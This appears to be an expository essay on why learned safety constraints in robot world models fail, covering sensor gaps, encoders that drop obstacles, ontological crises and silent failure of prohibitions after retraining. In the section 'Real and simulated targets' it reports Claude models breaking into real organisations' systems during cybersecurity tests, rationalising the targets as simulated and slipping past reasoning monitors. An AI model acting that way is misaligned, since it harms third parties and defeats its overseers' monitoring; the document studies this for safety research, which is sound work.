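To produce an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the rule that the wax must not exceed 72°C. The arm carried a colour camera and an infrared camera. They recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm to lift the pan, and labelled violations automatically from the infrared images. One world model received only colour images and the other received both. They then trained a filter in each model and ran each filter 20 times against a controller that held the pan on the hotplate. The filter with infrared lifted the pan every time. The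 colour-only filter failed to lift it and prevent burning in 85% of trials.

The labels already came from the infrared camera, so better labels wouldn't have helped. In the case of the crushed cable, the supervisor's labels fitted both the right rule and a wrong one. Here the labels fitted only the right rule, but the colour images didn't contain enough information for the filter to apply it.

The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax got too hot, but its fallback action left the pan where it was. This may be because the colour-only model predicted as much danger from lifting the pan as from leaving it. When Kim and colleagues gave both models a recorded sequence in which the arm lifted the pan, the colour-only model wrongly predicted a violation. Across the held-out recordings, it predicted violations that didn't occur in about 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model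 with infrared.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows a worse possibility. They placed a small vehicle in a hot zone, where its temperature rises until it drives out, and drew the colour images so that burn marks appear only after it has left. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle out in time. The colour-only filter made it stop inside, where it overheated without any visible burn. Stopping made sense given what the filter had learned, because violations had only ever become visible after the vehicle left the zone. A warehouse robot with a similar constraint might learn to avoid broken switches by never testing any.

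For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the rule was not to spill. The colour camera could show spilled grains but not the contents of the bottle. A second model got evidence about the contents from a touch sensor on the gripper. Kim and colleagues collected 650 recordings, half with an empty bottle, and counted more than five spilled grains as a violation.

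The filter here is simpler. It has the world model simulate the next few steps and switches to a fallback if the highest predicted probability of a spill is too high. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the controller poured unhindered while the predictions were recorded. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that went on to cause a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

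The warehouse could have both problems. The robot has to estimate whether the contacts inside the switch are too hot. If its camera can see a crushed cable but can't see whether a closed box holds paper or steel bolts, the robot also has to predict whether setting the box down will crush the cable.

### Why 87% accuracy meant so little

To look for such gaps before the robot is in use, an engineer can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's internal activations, and measure how often it is right. For the wax, a probe on the encoded colour images was right a seemingly adequate 87% of the time, although the robot failed in most trials.

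Kim and colleagues recommend measuring *mutual information* instead. If $Y$ is the label (safe or unsafe) and $X$ is the observation, then

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the observation and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a number between 0, when the observation reveals nothing, and 1, when it settles the matter. The colour images scored 0.22 and the infrared images 0.80.

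A made-up example shows how 0.22 and 87% can occur together. Suppose 15 of 100 images show overheated wax. A classifier that labels every image "safe" is right for 85 of them, but its labels carry no information because they are always the same. A slightly better classifier that detects 4 of the 15 violations and raises 2 false alarms is 87% accurate, even though it misses the other 11. Its balanced accuracy is about 62%, close to the 63% that Kim and colleagues report for the wax.

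The information values are rough. The probe gives only a lower bound, so a better probe might find more information in the colour images. For the wax, Kim and colleagues also tested on only a tenth of 40 recordings. Still, they used the same procedure for both cameras, and the difference between 0.22 and 0.80 agrees with what the robots did.

The measure also can't detect a prediction gap. Colour images of the rice task scored 0.96, because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. To find this gap, Kim and colleagues compared the models' forecasts over 16 steps with what happened. Both models were right about 98% of the time, probably because most forecasts were easy. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times as often.

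### Two remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper method that would use the extra sensor during training but only the colour camera afterwards.

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Training can't add temperature information to the colour images, and the information measure stayed low, at 0.15. But the model had to learn how heat responds to actions, such as wax cooling once the pan leaves the hotplate. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. They can't say whether the gain came from better latents or better predictions. Because training was somewhat unstable, they report results for the best saved version of each filter.

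The new filter could intervene correctly, but it often did so too early. A reading of 0.75 on the infrared scale counts as a violation. The new filter intervened at 0.52 on average, with a wide spread, while the filter with infrared input intervened at about 0.70. A cook using the new filter would therefore lose many pans of wax that were still safe.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues changed only the threshold. They set it from the 50 recorded spills, much as Nath and colleagues had done with held-out violations, so that the filter should let through at most about 12% of new spills. The colour-only model had assigned such low probabilities to some real spills that its threshold was 0.02, so the robot could pour only if the predicted chance of a spill was below 2%. The threshold for the model with touch was 0.24.

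With a full bottle, both filters then allowed the pour in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of 50 trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. The colour-only filter prevented most spills because it blocked most pours, at almost the same rate for full and empty bottles. Its constraint still didn't refer to the rice.

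Abrupt switching to the fallback can also make a robot too cautious. In the bag experiment, Nakamura and Bishop's team found that it often stopped the robot from lifting the bag at all. A classifier's score jumps at the edge of the forbidden region, so the value function gives little guidance until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues trained a smoother score from the same labels, let the value function learn from the ordinary controller's actions too, and corrected each action only as far as necessary. The robot then completed the task safely in 80% of trials, up from 38%. These changes help when the violation is visible, but not when it depends on something the camera doesn't record, such as temperature.

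### An obstacle that the encoder drops

An encoder can also drop something that is plainly in the image, as Mootz and colleagues pointed out with their proof. They studied the consequences in a simulation in which a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, they put a block at a random place, visible to the camera but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block while moving or while braking afterwards. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

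To measure how cautious a filter must be with a given latent, Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded actions into cells, each holding similar latents and similar actions. They call the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard the *overlap*. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and blocks every recorded hazard must also refuse the safe actions in those hazards' cells, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap. The filters that Mootz and colleagues ran read the latent directly and can make distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is a way to compare latents rather than a limit on every filter. It also depends on how finely the cells are divided.

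They compared three designs. The first trains a classifier on top of an unchanged world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. They set each design's threshold so that the filter should accept about 2% of hazards.

| | Classifier on the world model | Labels added to the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
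|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of the goals with no filter, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, 7% of episodes ended in a collision, more than with either of the other two filters. Most of these collisions were with a wall.

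The second and third rows matter most for prohibitions. All three filters met their target for hazards in general, but the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It still met the overall target because it caught most collisions with walls, whose danger it could judge from the ball's position and speed. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would conclude that "do not hit anything" was working, although nothing in the constraint represented the block.

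Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model refused both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder judged both pushes correctly in 86% of pairs.

The separate encoder, which worked from the same images, is therefore a promising remedy when engineers know what they want to protect and can label it. Surprisingly, adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, though Mootz and colleagues trained that version only once. Their results come from one maze and one world model. They also set the thresholds using random actions and left actions chosen by a planner to later work.

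### Real and simulated targets

Agents built on language models usually learn about their surroundings from text, such as instructions and the output of other programs. A rule against breaking into other people's computers can restrain such an agent only if the agent can tell whether a computer really belongs to someone else. That may be hard during a test of hacking skill, in which the agent is supposed to break into the computers of invented companies.

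According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), some Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It added that test environments often contain realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real.

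On this account, the incidents look like an estimation gap. One model, Claude Mythos 5, could state the rule, and wrote early on that its planned step would be unacceptable on the real internet. But it then decided that it was in a simulation, never revisited the question, and classed almost nothing it encountered as real.

Anthropic's fuller assessment in September 2026 makes that reading much less convincing. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding events. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. The outputs therefore did contain evidence that the systems were real, and the model was able to recognise it. Anthropic now attributes the error to biased reasoning, in which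 the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

This case is closer to the block in the maze than to the wax, because the relevant fact was in the input. But nobody has shown whether the model lost that fact, or where. Anthropic's tools for reading internal activations gave weak evidence that the model sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state reflected.

A further experiment indicates that recognising that the internet was real wouldn't have been enough to stop the model. Just before the model committed to its harmful plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies saying that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from continuing by the same route. A missing representation alone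 can't easily explain the difference between these results, which is probably due in part to what the model was disposed to do.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted target because it was reachable and had the same name as the invented one. This is a failure of binding, because the model attached the name in the instructions to the wrong company. The model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

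Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and they accepted that description.

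## What a revision of the model does to an attached prohibition

Suppose the warehouse robot's sensors supply the facts it needs, its constraint reads a variable that tracks whether pressing the stop switch would halt the robot, and the constraint passes every test. The company later retrains the world model on new recordings. This is a *revision*, a term that covers any change to the model, from a small update to replacement by a model trained from scratch. The engineers leave the constraint alone because the rule hasn't changed. But the constraint is a function of the model's latents, which may stand for different things after the revision.

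### The ontological crisis and a quieter version of it

De Blanc described the general form of this problem, the *ontological crisis*, in 2011. The designers write the agent's goal as a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every state in its current ontology $O_0$. When the agent comes to believe that a different ontology, $O_1$, describes its surroundings better, it can't rank the new states because $U$ has no values for them. De Blanc holds that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals.

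De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer among its basic objects and may not appear in the model at all, so it is unclear how the agent should rate any state. Designers could prevent this problem by never letting the ontology change, but de Blanc thinks such an agent wouldn't be very powerful. He proposes translating the goal instead, by matching the states of the new model to states of the old one that behave similarly.

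In Arbital's diamond example, the AI never reaches this impasse. It can consider only worlds made of classical atoms, so it explains nuclear physics away as a simulation on a giant computer instead of adopting a new ontology. Its utility function can still count the diamonds in any world the AI considers, but it now counts those in the supposed world around the computer, and the AI is indifferent to the diamonds we would point to. The article leaves open how such an AI would behave.

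Arbital describes this AI as one that cares only about "fundamental carbon", meaning carbon atoms without parts. It would act in exactly the same way if it did believe in quarks but gave every world containing them the same utility. To see why, let $Q$ be the set of worlds with quarks, $k$ the constant utility they all receive, and $P(h)$ the probability of a world $h$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

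$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = k\,P(Q) + \sum_{h \notin Q} P(h)\,U(h,a).$$

Nothing the AI does changes which physics is true, so the first term is the same for every action. The AI's choices therefore depend entirely on the worlds outside $Q$, even if it gives them a total probability of one in a thousand.

The article is about goals, but the same situation can be worse for a prohibition. Suppose an agent rejects any action whose probability of breaking a rule is above 0.01, and the constraint detects violations only in worlds outside $Q$ and returns 0 inside it. If the worlds outside $Q$ have a total probability of 0.001, the computed probability of a violation can never exceed 0.001, so every action passes. The goal still ranks the agent's actions, because shrinking all the differences by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but the prohibition's threshold stays at 0.01.

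In de Blanc's crisis, nobody can evaluate the function on the new states, so the agent can't proceed. When a constraint fails this way, it is a *loud failure*. In a *silent failure*, the constraint keeps returning "no violation" after it has lost its referent. The difference matters for engineers because nothing signals an error in a silent failure.

Whether the failure is loud or silent can depend on a detail as trivial as the size of the latent state. A classifier built to read 544 numbers will crash if the new model's latent state has 600. If the new latent state also has 544, the classifier will run and return a score, whatever the numbers now represent. A loud failure protects the switch only if the error stops the robot. If a programmer has set the software to log errors and carry on, the robot will keep running without a working prohibition, as it would after a silent failure.

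### Five things that can happen to a variable

According to the Arbital article, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of. The problem should therefore arise even in a warehouse robot, which is unlikely to discover new physics. A practical agent would use what the article calls a multi-level map, representing wings to work out how an aeroplane flies and atoms to do chemistry. A goal or rule would have to keep referring to the same things as the agent moves between levels and reorganises them.

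The corresponding events are routine for the robot. The company might compress the world model to run on a cheaper chip, or add recordings from a second warehouse to its training data. Either change could rearrange the latents even though the building is the same.

Revisions differ in what they do to the variable that the constraint reads. Suppose that before the revision, the number at position 17 of the latent state tracks whether the stop switch works.

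| Effect on the variable | Example | What the old constraint does |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or moved | The state of the switch is now at position 203, and position 17 holds the brightness of the aisle | Judges plans by their effect on the lighting |
| Split | The new model tracks separately whether a press stops the wheels and whether it stops the lifting fork | Reads at most one of the two |
| Merged | One variable now covers the general condition of the switch, the wall lamp and the fire extinguisher | Confuses a blown bulb with a broken switch, or misses a broken switch among sound equipment |
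| Left in place but no longer updated | The model predicts stopping from other variables, and position 17 stays at one value | Gives the same verdict on every plan |
| Removed | The new model doesn't represent the switch at all | Stops with an error, or reads whatever is now at position 17 |

In a real network, a property is often spread over many positions as a pattern, which the constraint reads. The same five things can happen to a pattern, and a single revision can cause several of them at once.

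A constraint is easiest to repair when its variable has only moved, since the model still contains the fact and the constraint just needs to be updated with the new position. Conventional software usually stops when a program uses a variable's old name. With a list of unlabelled numbers, a constraint that reads position 17 keeps running after the variable has moved, because there is still a number at that position.

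A split can raise a question that the old model couldn't express. In Arbital's example, an AI that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know all the relevant facts about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much those facts matter. Pressing the robot's switch had always stopped the wheels and the fork together. If the robot now finds a plan that disables only the stop for the fork, a wiring diagram won't settle whether this is tampering, so the people who wrote the rule have to decide.

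Merging is worse than moving because it can destroy information. Two situations that differ only in the state of the switch may now produce the same latent state, and Mootz and colleagues prove that no constraint on that latent state can then distinguish them. Removal is most likely when tracking a variable doesn't improve predictions on the training data, which may be true of the switch if nobody pressed it in the new recordings.

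### Armstrong's ranking by danger

Stuart Armstrong sorted ontological crises differently in a short informal typology from October 2011, which is listed as further reading in the *Ontological Crisis* wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. His starting example is an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time and then discovers relativity, in which there is no single time to measure pleasure over. In the table's terms, "time" has split. The agent might start accelerating happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

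Armstrong ranks crises by how dangerous the agent is afterwards. The agent is harmless if it can no longer make sense of the world, but he thinks this is very unlikely because the agent's own observations probably led it to the new model. It is slightly more dangerous if its goal is so scrambled that its actions make no difference to whether the goal is met. If its actions can still make a difference, he rates the danger as very high, although people might notice how bizarre the goal has become. He gives his highest rating to a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, since this is hard to notice. With only a little noise, the danger is somewhat lower, partly because some of the precautions built into the goal may still work.

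Others on the forum disputed which outcomes the ranking treated as harmless. One replied that an agent can lose its overall goal while its parts keep working, so a part built to manage memory, for instance, might end up directing the rest. On this view, an agent shuts down in a controlled way only if its designers have arranged for it. The same applies to a robot whose constraint has failed loudly.

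Armstrong's ranking is useful because it emphasizes detection, and LessWrong's entry also warns that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. But Armstrong treats the agent's values as one function that a crisis disturbs to a greater or lesser degree. If position 17 stops updating, the robot keeps its goal of delivering pallets and loses only a precaution. On Armstrong's scale this is a small disturbance, the kind that might leave precautions working, even though it removes the precaution the engineers cared about.

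### An invented example of silent failure

Here is how that could happen, using invented numbers. The robot rejects a plan if the predicted probability that the switch will be broken, $P(\text{switch broken})$, is above 0.01. It can deliver a heavy pallet by a long route or by a shortcut that takes the pallet over the cable between the switch and the motors.

| | Long way round | Shortcut over the cable |
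|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Old model: P(switch broken) | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Old verdict | Accept | Reject |
| New model: P(switch broken) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| New model: chance that a stop command halts the robot | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| New verdict | Accept | Accept |

During retraining, the model learned to predict stopping directly from the condition of the cable and the motors. This was an improvement, but it made the old "switch broken" variable redundant, and the variable no longer receives any useful input. Its most accurate output is now the average in the data, in which one switch in a thousand was broken, so it stays at 0.001 for every plan.

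The new model accurately predicts that the shortcut will reduce the chance of stopping the robot from 0.99 to 0.05, but the constraint doesn't use that prediction. A test of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong, and the delivery records would show a small improvement, since the robot now saves 30 seconds whenever it takes the shortcut.

The model's two outputs for the shortcut contradict each other. If the switch is intact with probability 0.999 and an intact switch works 99% of the time, a stop command should succeed about 99% of the time ($0.999 \times 0.99 \approx 0.989$), not 5%. An engineer who compared the two numbers would find the fault, but to compare them she would need to know which part of the revised model stands for "a stop command halts the robot". That requires at least one binding to have survived the revision.

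### Lost goals and lost prohibitions

Now suppose the retraining had instead frozen the variable for "the pallet is at the loading dock". The robot uses this goal every time it compares plans, so it would almost immediately start leaving pallets in the wrong places or not moving them at all, and someone would soon notice.

A prohibition affects what the robot does only when it would otherwise choose a forbidden plan. The rest of the time, the robot behaves the same even if the constraint has stopped working. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shortcut is the best plan for one delivery in 10,000 and that the robot makes 200 deliveries a day. The robot would then run for 50 days on average before the fault changed its behaviour, and the first sign of that change would be the crushed cable. An acceptance test of 1,000 deliveries would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

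When a system loses a goal, the loss therefore tends to be noticeable, but losing a prohibition tends to have no visible effect until the forbidden act becomes useful. This argument is based on how planners use goals and prohibitions, not on an experiment, and it holds only under certain conditions.

The effect on the prohibition depends mainly on how the software treats a term it can't resolve. If a missing variable counts as "no violation", the prohibition stops working without any warning. If it counts as a violation, the robot rejects every plan and stands still, which is at least as noticeable as a lost goal. De Blanc mentions a related design in which the designers give utilities for only some states of a model and the agent generalises to the rest. For a prohibition, the designers would have to decide whether unrated states are permitted or forbidden.

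A cautious default is therefore worth having, but it applies only when the software detects that a term is unresolved. In the example, the term resolves to 0.001, so the default does not apply.

The value at which a variable freezes affects whether engineers notice the fault. If it freezes at 1, the robot refuses to move, and engineers investigate and repair it. But people usually forbid acts that are rare in the training data, so a variable that outputs the average because it has lost its inputs will usually stay close to "no violation". The robot then seems to be working, and engineers have little reason to inspect it. After a few months, most of the frozen constraints still in service are likely to be permissive.

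A prohibition that has lost its referent can block harmless actions as well as allow forbidden ones, and people sometimes notice the fault because the system is too cautious. If position 17 now holds the brightness of the aisle, the robot may refuse to carry anything tall past a lamp, which would puzzle people and perhaps lead them to the cause. In the experiment with the opaque bottle, the colour-only filter blocked most of the harmless pours.

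How soon anyone notices the loss depends on how often the lost term would have changed the choice of plan, not on whether the rule is phrased as a goal or a prohibition. A robot that lost "do not drive into the shelves" would hit one within the hour, because its shortest routes often run close to them. Losing "do not tamper with the off switch" will often change almost none of the robot's plans, because damaging the switch gains the robot nothing until the switch gets in its way. Goals can also fail unnoticed. The agents in CoinRun had learned to run to the end of the level, and nobody could have told this from their scores while the coin was always there.

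This suggests turning such a prohibition into a task the robot has to complete regularly. For example, if the robot had to pass a weekly test in which a technician presses the button, a broken switch would make it fail. But the test would detect the break only after it had happened.

### Learning the word again

The strongest objection to this, from a comment on Arbital's article, is that whatever process taught a system the word "programmer" could teach it again under a new theory of physics. The commenter thinks it even more likely that no separate relearning step would be needed, because the system's beliefs about who the programmers are would help shape its beliefs about physics and adjust along with them.

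What the robot already knows can also affect how its model is revised. Suppose the robot knows that its supervisor signed yesterday's work orders. It would be hard to explain those signatures with a revised model that contains nothing corresponding to the supervisor. The robot would then have evidence against that model, and a good revision would keep something that corresponds to her.

A later comment, apparently by the same person, reports that the concern still seemed serious after six months of discussion and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. The commenter argues that, since everyone agrees hand-written definitions won't work, the real case for worrying about ontology must be subtler, and that nobody had yet set it out fully in public. The commenter does accept that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

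Human experience gives the objection some support. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that people often grasp one another's concepts from very few examples and can tell when someone else has understood.

The objection holds for some of the revisions in the table. Attaching an existing goal or prohibition to a revised model is called *rebinding*. If the variable has only moved, engineers can rebind the rule by training a new classifier on the new latents with the same labelled images. They should therefore keep those images and recompute the binding when the model changes, instead of storing "position 17" permanently. If the new model has dropped the relevant information, training a new classifier won't help unless someone restores that information.

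It also matters which part of the system relearns. In the invented example, the world model had already learned everything it needed about stopping the robot, but the constraint still didn't work. A robot might use the word "switch" correctly in conversation while its constraint reads an obsolete variable. The commenter's process protects the switch only if it also supplies the constraint's binding every time the model changes. A company can arrange this for scheduled retraining, but it is much harder for a model that updates itself every hour, because someone has to check each new binding and a silent failure gives no sign of which update needs attention.

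Repeating the original training on the new model may not restore the prohibition, because the old labels can fit several rules that the new model distinguishes. Suppose the engineers have 500 labelled images, and in every one the red housing and the circuit behind it are either both intact or both broken. The old model has a single variable for "switch", so the labels seem to fit just one rule. The new model represents the housing and the circuit separately, so "the housing is intact", "the circuit is intact" and "both are intact" fit all 500 labels equally well. If a pallet then crushes the cable behind a rack but leaves the housing intact, a constraint that has learned the housing rule reports no violation. Retraining reproduces the old verdicts on the old cases but may go wrong when only the housing or only the circuit is broken.

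Christiano and colleagues set aside the question of how to extend a partial translation between two models to unfamiliar cases. They call this problem "model splintering" and describe it as in some sense the other half of ontology identification. They think that translating a model once and rebinding a goal as an agent learns differ mostly in framing.

Translating the model's internal state into human concepts, which is their half of the problem, can also get harder as the model improves. They think the hard cases are those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of that state, and the worst are those where the translation is more complicated than the model itself. The reporter (the part that answers questions about the model's internal state) can then easily describe structure that people are looking for but that isn't in the model.

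Preferring simple reporters may not help. Another comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that a strong demand for simplicity could rule out the direct translator, which may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. The human simulator only has to work out what a person would conclude, and a more detailed model of cables and relays doesn't make that more complicated. So a relearning process that once found the honest translation could, after a revision, settle on "the supervisor thinks the switch is fine".

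Christiano and colleagues describe a form of relearning that might avoid this. A person who doesn't know how the model represents diamond could supply a few facts about it, such as that it is rare, comes from the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. The training procedure would then search for any function of the model's internals that fits those facts. A few facts may be enough to pick out diamond, and people could check the result against everything else they know about it.

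For the switch, the facts might be that pressing it stops the motors, that its wiring appears on the building's electrical plan, and that a technician tests it on Mondays. The method needs a set of candidate functions that excludes the human simulator, because a simulated person would describe diamonds or switches just as consistently. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a set the main difficulty and aren't sure one exists.

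## Translating a prohibition from the old model into the new one

Relearning a prohibition from its old labels doesn't settle how to treat cases that the old model couldn't tell apart. Engineers could instead keep the old constraint, match the new model's states to the old model's, and forbid a new state if the constraint forbade its old counterpart. De Blanc proposed an algorithm for finding these counterparts.

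### De Blanc's algorithm

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The matrix $T^a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, with one column for each starting state. The matrix $A$ contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

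The translation is a matrix $\phi$ with one column for each new state. The column gives the probability that this new state corresponds to each of the old states. If $U$ is a utility function on the old states, the agent rates a new state $s$ by averaging over its possible counterparts $t$:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t).$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc requires that each model be able to simulate the other. This requires a second matrix $\psi$ that maps old states to new ones. He writes it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse. The agent can predict an action's effect in a new state by translating the state into the old model with $\phi$, applying $T_0^a$, and translating the result back with $\psi$. With a good translation, the result is close to the new model's own prediction, so $\psi T_0^a \phi \approx T_1^a$. The same test in the other direction gives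 $\phi T_1^a \psi \approx T_0^a$. The models should also predict similar sensor readings, so $A_0\phi \approx A_1$ and $A_1\psi \approx A_0$.

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The algorithm looks for the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

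$$\sum_a \Big[ D(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \phi) + D(T_0^a \,\|\, \phi T_1^a \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms that makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows his description in words. His program starts from random matrices and makes small changes that lower the total until no small change lowers it further.

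### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, here called W, X, Y and Z. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand in Z, at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best $\phi$ from 10 runs was:

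| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell X | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell Y | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility was 1 in Z and 0 elsewhere, so the translated utility is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$ and the agent goes to the right end. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer, but says stopping one cell short might also be defensible because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

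Even this solution can't make four cells behave exactly like five. If the agent steps left from cell 3, the new model predicts cell 2 with certainty. Cell 3 translates to X or Y in the old model with about equal probability, so a step left leads to W or X. De Blanc's $\psi$ translates that result to cell 1 with probability 0.510, cell 2 with 0.355 and cell 3 with 0.134. The low probability for cell 2 adds about 1.04 to the total that the program is minimising.

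### A forbidden cell in the middle

De Blanc doesn't discuss prohibitions, and the calculation that follows isn't in his paper, but it uses his published matrix. Suppose a cable crosses the floor in Y, so the robot must not enter that cell. The old constraint is $c = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, and its translation is

$$c \circ \phi = (0,\ 0,\ 0.496,\ 1,\ 0).$$

Cell 4 is forbidden and cell 3 is half-forbidden. If the planner counts a score of 0.5 or more as a violation, it allows the robot into cell 3.

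Whether that is safe depends on where the cable is. Suppose the corridor is 20 metres long and the cable crosses it 11 metres from the left end. With four equal cells, Y runs from 10 to 15 metres, so the old constraint protected the cable. With five, the cable falls in cell 3, which runs from 8 to 12 metres and which the translated constraint doesn't forbid. The robot can therefore drive over the cable but must stay off an empty stretch of floor.

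Whether cell 3 is forbidden also depends on which solution the search happens to find. The corridor is symmetric, so the mirror image of de Blanc's solution has exactly the same total. In the mirror image, cell 3 corresponds to Y with probability 0.503, so the same threshold forbids it.

A goal involving Y would be easier for the planner to handle than a prohibition on Y. If the robot's goal were to stand in Y, the translated utilities would be the same five numbers, and the robot would go to cell 4, which has the highest. Cell 4 might be the wrong cell, but the planner would have a clear answer and people could see where the robot went. To follow a prohibition, the planner must correctly judge whether each cell the robot might enter is forbidden.

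A prohibition on Z, however, would carry over as well as de Blanc's goal did. The robot's sensors identify the ends of the corridor, whereas X and Y produce the same reading and differ only in how many steps they are from each end. If the robot could sense the cable, the sensor terms would favour matching Y to the new cell with the same reading. This method is therefore least reliable for prohibitions about things that the sensors don't identify, such as the inside of a switch.

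Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the limit that the warehouse robot used for a broken switch, keeps the cable safe because the robot must then avoid both cell 3 and cell 4. The forbidden part of the corridor grows from a quarter to two-fifths. That seems acceptable for one revision, but each further translation could blur the boundary again and forbid more of the floor.

### What the matching leaves out

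De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. For example, if a state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, each model has about a million states, and $\phi$ has about a trillion entries. Even in the corridor, the program found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. In a warehouse, nobody could tell which solution was sensible by looking at the matrix.

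The method assumes fixed actions as well as fixed sensors. De Blanc leaves time steps of different lengths and continuous models to later work. A learned world model whose state is a list of 544 numbers is continuous, so the algorithm doesn't apply to it without changes.

De Blanc also requires that $\phi$ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. The method can therefore be used when nobody understands the new model, but it can't distinguish two things that play the same part in the robot's predictions. Suppose two fire doors work identically, and the supervisor has forbidden the robot to block the left one because the evacuation plan depends on it. If the rest of the model is symmetric too, a translation that swaps the doors scores just as well as the correct one. The program also returns its best match even when that match is poor, so guaranteeing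 that a counterpart exists requires separate conditions.

These problems would be easier to manage if people could inspect the translation before the robot used it. De Blanc suggests something similar. The programmer would define the utility function on one ontology that people can understand. Before anyone switched the agent on, software would translate the function to every other ontology the agent might adopt. That works only if the designers can list those ontologies in advance.

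### Model splintering

De Blanc's $\phi$ always gives cell 3 a score, even though the old rule doesn't settle what that score should be. Stuart Armstrong's work starts from this gap. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, he calls it *model splintering* when the features on which someone built a goal break down. He sees a continuum from a car in a new colour to a change in the basic theory of physics. One of his examples is temperature, where the everyday notion of hot and cold led to both the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and the study of how warmth feels.

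In Armstrong's formal version, a model is a triple $M = (F, E, Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, such as pressure or whether a cover is open. $E$ is the set of situations the model covers, each described by its features. $Q$ is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A new model $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ *refines* the old one if it covers at least the same situations and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map $q$ takes each situation in a part $E_0^*$ of $E^*$ to its old description, usually by dropping the new details. Many new situations can have the same old description.

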